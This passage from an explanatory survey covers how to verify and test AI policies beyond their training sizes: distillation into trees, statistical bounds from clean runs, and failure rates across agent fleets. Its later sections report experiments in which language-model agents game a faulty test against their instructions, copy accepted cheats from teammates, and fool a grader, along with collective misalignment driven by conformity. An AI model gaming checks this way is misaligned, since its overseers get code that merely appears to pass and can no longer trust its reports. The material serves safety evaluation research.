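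The tree did much worse at a task in which several stations share one communication channel and each should send a message without a collision. With five stations, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.70 and the tree with probability 0.05. The tree came from systems with two and three stations, so none of its tests refer to the fourth or fifth. It also refers to stations by number, which the features of a general policy never do.

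Model checking can still establish how well such a tree performs at a particular size, but each size needs its own check. Networks whose weights are written directly by a language model, as in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), also need a separate check for each size. A language model can write the weights directly because small networks can represent rules exactly, using step functions like the penalties in Sälzer and Lange's proof. All 18 networks in the main experiment achieved the best possible probability of success on the instance they were written for. But of six networks written for two transport jobs, only four were also certain to complete three jobs.

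### Replacing a network with a tree

Distillation fits a program to a trained network's decisions. A proof about the program applies to the network only if the two always agree or if their differences cannot affect the proved property. Otherwise, the proof covers the deployed system only if the program replaces the network.

Farooq and Iqbal distilled their drones' communication policies into trees with about 1,800 decision points each. The trees matched only 78.2% of the networks' choices when given the drones' raw observations, but 97.9% when given 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

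That still leaves 2.1% of decisions on which tree and network differ, or about four per drone in a flight of 200 steps. After the first difference, the drones may end up in situations that the tree would have avoided. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With these numbers, the limit is

0.003 + 200 · 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

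which gives no information because no probability can exceed 1. To bring the limit below their threshold of 1%, tree and network could disagree at most once in about 28,600 decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on simulations to link the networks to the trees. The networks led to collisions in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated flights with five drones, compared with 0.3% calculated for the trees. This is good evidence that the networks behave like the trees under those conditions, but it is not a proof that they do.

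Even the figures for the trees are estimates, because they too depend on simulated data. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these data could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. They write that the total would stay well below 1%, but the possible error alone exceeds that.

Flying the drones with the trees would remove the need to transfer results to the network, but could make the drones less effective. In the model, teams controlled by trees captured all their targets in 43.8% of flights, compared with 48.2% for teams controlled by networks in simulation.

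### Tasks that do not fit into a program

Stein and colleagues' proofs require an exact model in which the program knows every relevant fact, each action has one certain outcome, and only the program's actions change the world. Many tasks that call for neural networks have no such model. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, for example, or how a crowd will move.

Their programs also plan everything in advance. Suppose one of the man's spanners breaks after he has tightened the first nut. He could run the program again from his current position, but the theorem would not cover the new plan, because every nut must be loose in a valid starting state. To cover such interruptions, the theorem would have to apply to every state in which the task is still solvable.

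*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies the approach beyond planning with discrete steps, to systems that move continuously and to games against an opponent. A language model proposes a policy that may allow several choices, and a verification tool checks that the policy never loses or gets stuck. The user still has to provide an exact model of the game.

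A program can also call a network while it runs, and the guarantee can still hold if the network only makes suggestions. In Spanner, a network could suggest which spanner to use for each nut. The program would check that the man is carrying that spanner and that it is usable. If either check failed, the program would choose a spanner itself. The proof then holds for any network, as with the run-time filters described earlier.

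When a network has only finitely many possible inputs, a table can replace it. Farooq and Iqbal did this for the part of their networks that weighs messages from other drones. They divided distances into 20 ranges and paired each range with each of the 128 possible messages, which gave 2,560 entries. The table covers every case the drones can encounter, but because it is coarser than the network, it matched the network's output only 96.2% of the time.

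If the network supplies facts that the program cannot check, the theorem applies only when those facts are correct. The proof covers every problem size, but this assumption can become less likely to hold as the problem grows. Suppose a camera system decides which spanners are usable and misjudges each one with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. It judges all of them correctly with probability 90% when there are 100 spanners, but only 37% when there are 1,000.

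## What tests show beyond the sizes used in training

Most trained policies have no proof that covers every size. Their developers instead run them on problems larger than those used in training and measure how often the policies succeed.

### Success on larger planning problems

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, did this in nine planning domains. They trained graph networks like those of Ståhlberg and colleagues, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. The policy always moves to the available state with the lowest estimate. The training examples came from an optimal planner and had 7 to 14 objects in Blocksworld and 8 to 15 in most other domains.

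Training produces a new version of the network after each pass through the examples, and someone has to choose one. Gros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

- by how closely the network's estimates match the planner's on a fixed set of slightly larger problems;
- by how many problems in a fixed set the policy solves;
- by how many problems it solves as the size keeps growing, with ten new problems at each size until it solves fewer than 30% of them.

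They then tested each chosen policy on random problems of every size. At each size they kept generating problems until the estimated success rate was accurate to within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. The test ended when the policy solved fewer than 30% of the problems at two sizes in a row. The table gives the largest size reached before that:

| Domain | Chosen by estimates | Chosen by fixed problems solved | Chosen by growing problems solved |
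|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Choosing a version of the policy by testing it on increasingly large problems gave the best result in all nine domains. All three methods of choosing picked from the same training runs, so a developer who picks the wrong version can lose more than half of the range of problem sizes the policy could handle.

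The test continues as long as a policy solves at least 30% of the problems, so these numbers are not sizes up to which the policies work. In Transport, the best policy's success rates at all sizes up to 67 add up to about 41, equivalent to solving every problem at 41 sizes and none at the rest. Gros and colleagues stopped the Ferry test early, once the success rate had settled above 30%, so the 148 does not mark a failure. The 13 for Logistics is below the largest training size.

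In a follow-up with the same main title, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks to score each available action directly. Plain imitation of the planner worked badly because the networks gave nearly the same score to every action. Adding a penalty that forces a gap between the scores of the planner's action and the others solved this. With the best type of network, the policies reached the test's upper limit of 100 objects in seven of ten domains, including Logistics, and the largest possible grid in an eighth. However, the Logistics training problems now had up to 40 objects instead of 15, so the penalty does not explain the whole improvement there.

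In Blocksworld, the policy's success still stopped at 55 blocks, perhaps partly because the test allowed only 100 + n actions for n blocks. Moving a block takes two actions, and some blocks must move twice. Well above 100 blocks, even a perfect policy would run out of actions on most random problems, and a slightly wasteful one would run out at much smaller sizes. The same type of policy solved 79% of competition problems with up to 488 blocks, with plans averaging 232 actions.

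### Problems of the same size can differ greatly

A success rate also depends on which problems of a given size the tester generates. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) compared a graph network with a program that was written by a language model and not proved correct, in a domain where satellites take pictures. On ordinary random problems with 10 to 100 objects, both solved 80% to 100%. They then generated problems of the same sizes in which every satellite starts with an instrument switched on. The network still solved nearly all of them, but the program's success rate dropped sharply because these starting states can trigger a bug in it.

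In a related experiment in *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues required only one satellite to start this way. The resulting problems were easier on the whole, yet the program solved only 40% to 80% of them. Most of this weakness had not shown up in the average over ordinary problems.

The number of objects can also be a poor measure of difficulty. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had to write complete plans for ordinary Transport problems, its success rate fell to nearly zero as the number of objects grew. The success rate stayed above 75% when the only task was to deliver one package at most two roads away, with a truck already beside it. These problems also had more trucks, packages and roads as they grew, but a good plan could ignore them.

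### What a run of successes establishes

Suppose a policy completes 300 independent runs at one size without failing. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate at that size is below about 1%. In general, N runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/N on the failure rate at the same confidence, so showing that a policy fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

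The calculation requires a fixed policy, test problems that resemble those the policy will face in use, and independent runs. If 256 agents influence one another, a session with all of them counts as one independent run, not 256.

The rule for when to stop testing can also cause errors. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* uses a rule by Chow and Robbins, which checks after each run whether the estimate looks accurate enough. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) classifies this rule as unsound because it can be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. For example, if the first five runs all succeed, the results don't vary, so testing may stop with an estimated success rate of exactly 100%. But a policy with a success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of starting with five successes. The 2024 paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which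 uses exact probabilities. The limit of 1% after 300 clean runs is a one-sided interval of this kind.

Testing more sizes takes more runs at each size. With 300 clean runs at each of 100 sizes, each of the 100 limits on the failure rate holds at 95% confidence, but some of them could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, a tester needs 757 clean runs per size, or 75,700 in total.

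Tests up to size 100 don't establish that a policy is safe at size 101, because a policy can never fail up to one size and then fail at the next, like the robots that ignore the lock when enough others are waiting. Extending a test result to larger sizes requires a premise about how the failure rate changes with size. For example, if the rate at most doubles whenever the size doubles, then a rate below 1% at size 100 implies a rate below 8% at size 800. The bounds on training length described earlier provide such a premise for certain transformers. Nobody has proved one for the planning policies above, and fitting a smooth curve to their measured success rates doesn't prove one.

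### How rare failures add up

A fleet can become less safe as it grows even if each agent stays equally reliable. If every agent fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n agents fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001:

| Agents | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

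To keep the probability that at least one of 10,000 agents fails at 1%, each agent may fail only about once in a million runs. If developers test agents one at a time, confirming that rate takes about three million runs without a failure.

Copies of the same network are unlikely to fail independently, because they have the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does. The probability of any failure is then 0.01% for a fleet of any size, but any failure in a fleet of 10,000 agents involves all of them. The expected number of failures in that fleet is one, the same as if the agents failed independently.

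Both calculations assume that an agent fails as often in a group as it does alone. This assumption can be badly wrong for agents that see one another's work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to get around a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

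When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' code from the previous round and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

To establish the cause, Vaid also planted records that differed in only one detail. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats had only a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

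These reactions alone can make a larger team behave worse. Suppose the agents are the same in every team, and each reads the whole record and cheats with probability 4% if the record contains only honest work and 94% if it contains an accepted cheat. The probability that someone cheats in the first round is 15% in a team of 4, 48% in a team of 16 and almost 100% in a team of 256. The expected share of cheaters in the second round is then 18%, 47% and 94%.

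If each agent on its own cheated with probability 0.01%, the probability that at least one agent in a group of 10,000 would cheat is still 63%. If 94% of the agents copied the cheating whenever anyone cheated in the first round, the expected number of cheaters in the second round would be about 5,900, compared with one if the agents acted independently.

Agents in large groups usually see only part of what the others do. Vaid therefore built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about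 the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end.

The difference between 44% and 2% may partly reflect other differences between the agents, because Vaid assigned only the planted cheaters' positions, not who would cheat later. The planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. The task also matters a great deal, since on another problem all 3,055 submissions in the networks followed the rule despite the planted cheaters.

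A large team did not by itself make agents cheat. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group of 100 discovered a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is still unclear how strongly cheats spread this way. In one incident, agents were unlikely to find the message board with the cheats unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

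### Experiments that vary the size of the group

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups of up to about 10,000 agents. In each step, two random agents each choose one of two words. They gain points if they choose the same word and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Most groups eventually settle on one word.

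In small groups, chance largely determines which word wins. As the group grows, one word wins more and more often, until it wins every time the group agrees. The size at which this happens ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A group can also settle on a different word from the one a single agent prefers. For example, a single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Someone who tested only one agent, or only five, would have predicted the wrong outcome for larger groups.

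Some safeguards stop working in larger groups. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents decided whether to give something to a partner, and could punish partners with a bad reputation by giving nothing. With 8 agents, reports about a selfish agent led to ten punishments. With 64 agents, none of the 945 decisions was a punishment, because no report reached an agent that was about to deal with the partner it described.

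Wu and Xiao explain such changes with a simple formula. The effect of a mechanism is roughly

q(N) · Δ,

where q(N) is the share of decisions that the information reaches in a group of N agents, and Δ is how much it changes a decision when it does. If several mechanisms operate, their effects add up, apart from interactions. In simulations with programmed agents, each victim told four others. As the group grew from 10 to 1,000 agents, q fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and the effect almost disappeared. A public record kept q near 0.93 and preserved the effect. A shared record can therefore maintain good behaviour in a large group, but in Vaid's experiments it also gave every agent access to the cheat.

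Reaching agreement can also become harder as groups grow. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) asked groups of small Qwen3 models to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. All the agents were cooperative, and it didn't matter which number they chose. Groups of 4 succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restored agreement by passing the agents' proposals through a classical consensus algorithm. As with the run-time filters for robots, reliability then depends less on the network and more on a rule that researchers can analyse.

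*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for why large groups may fail to agree. Let m be the share of agents who hold opinion A minus the share who hold opinion B. An agent that sees everyone's opinions adopts A with probability ½(tanh(βm) + 1), where β measures how strongly it follows the majority. After one round, the expected value of m is tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. A slight majority therefore grows if β is greater than 1 and shrinks if β is less than 1.

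Group size affects whether a majority grows only if β changes with size. For some models, β falls as the list of opinions gets longer, and the group stops reaching agreement once β drops below 1. The agents recognize a majority of 75% to 25% at every size tested, but they get worse at recognizing a narrow one as the group grows. The paper suggests that this happens because attention is spread over a long list.

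Group size sometimes matters less. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how social norms form among language-model agents, the main effects on behaviour were largely the same in groups of 3 to 8. This range is too narrow to show whether the same is true of hundreds of agents.

### What a test of one agent can predict

Testing an agent alone shows how it behaves when nobody influences it, but predicting a group also requires knowing how the agent reacts to everything the others might do. This is possible in Flint and colleagues' game because an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. The researchers obtained the model's choice probabilities for every state and used them to simulate large groups without running the model again. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those from the models themselves. An equation for infinitely large groups also explains why one word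 always wins above a certain size.

A coding agent can encounter too many different messages for such a table, so testers have to choose which ones to try. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. The instructions also affect whether agents cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated. A single-agent test with the team's instructions would therefore have revealed the problem.

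A model that predicts a single step accurately may still be wrong about where the group ends up. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that a classical model, in which agents average their neighbours' opinions, predicted the next step reasonably well but not the group's final state. *Physics of Agents* (2026) had more success with a statistical model fitted to data from interacting agents. The model predicted individual opinions and approximately reproduced group outcomes for new questions and new networks, but the paper leaves the effects of larger populations to future work.

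Wu and Xiao's method, which combines measurements of single decisions with calculations of who receives which information, makes predictions for larger groups. When they applied it to a published model, it correctly predicted the form of the change but underestimated the group size at which the change occurs by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Its inputs can also become outdated. The share of agents that gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the commercial model's name stayed the same.

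Two groups of the same size, with the same agents, can also behave differently because of what happened to them earlier. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a stubborn minority could push populations of agents that behave well when questioned alone into a misaligned state, and they stayed there after the minority left. A test that starts from a fresh group therefore covers only one possible history.

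Even the largest of these experiments covers only the sizes and conditions that the researchers tried. In Vaid's networks, each agent sees six neighbours however many agents there are, which could help to extend the results to larger networks. If someone could prove that an agent never cheats whatever its six neighbours submit, no network of such agents would contain a cheat, at any size. By the calculation above, Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest responses show only that it cheats in fewer than about 3.5% of cases like those tested, which falls short of such a proof.
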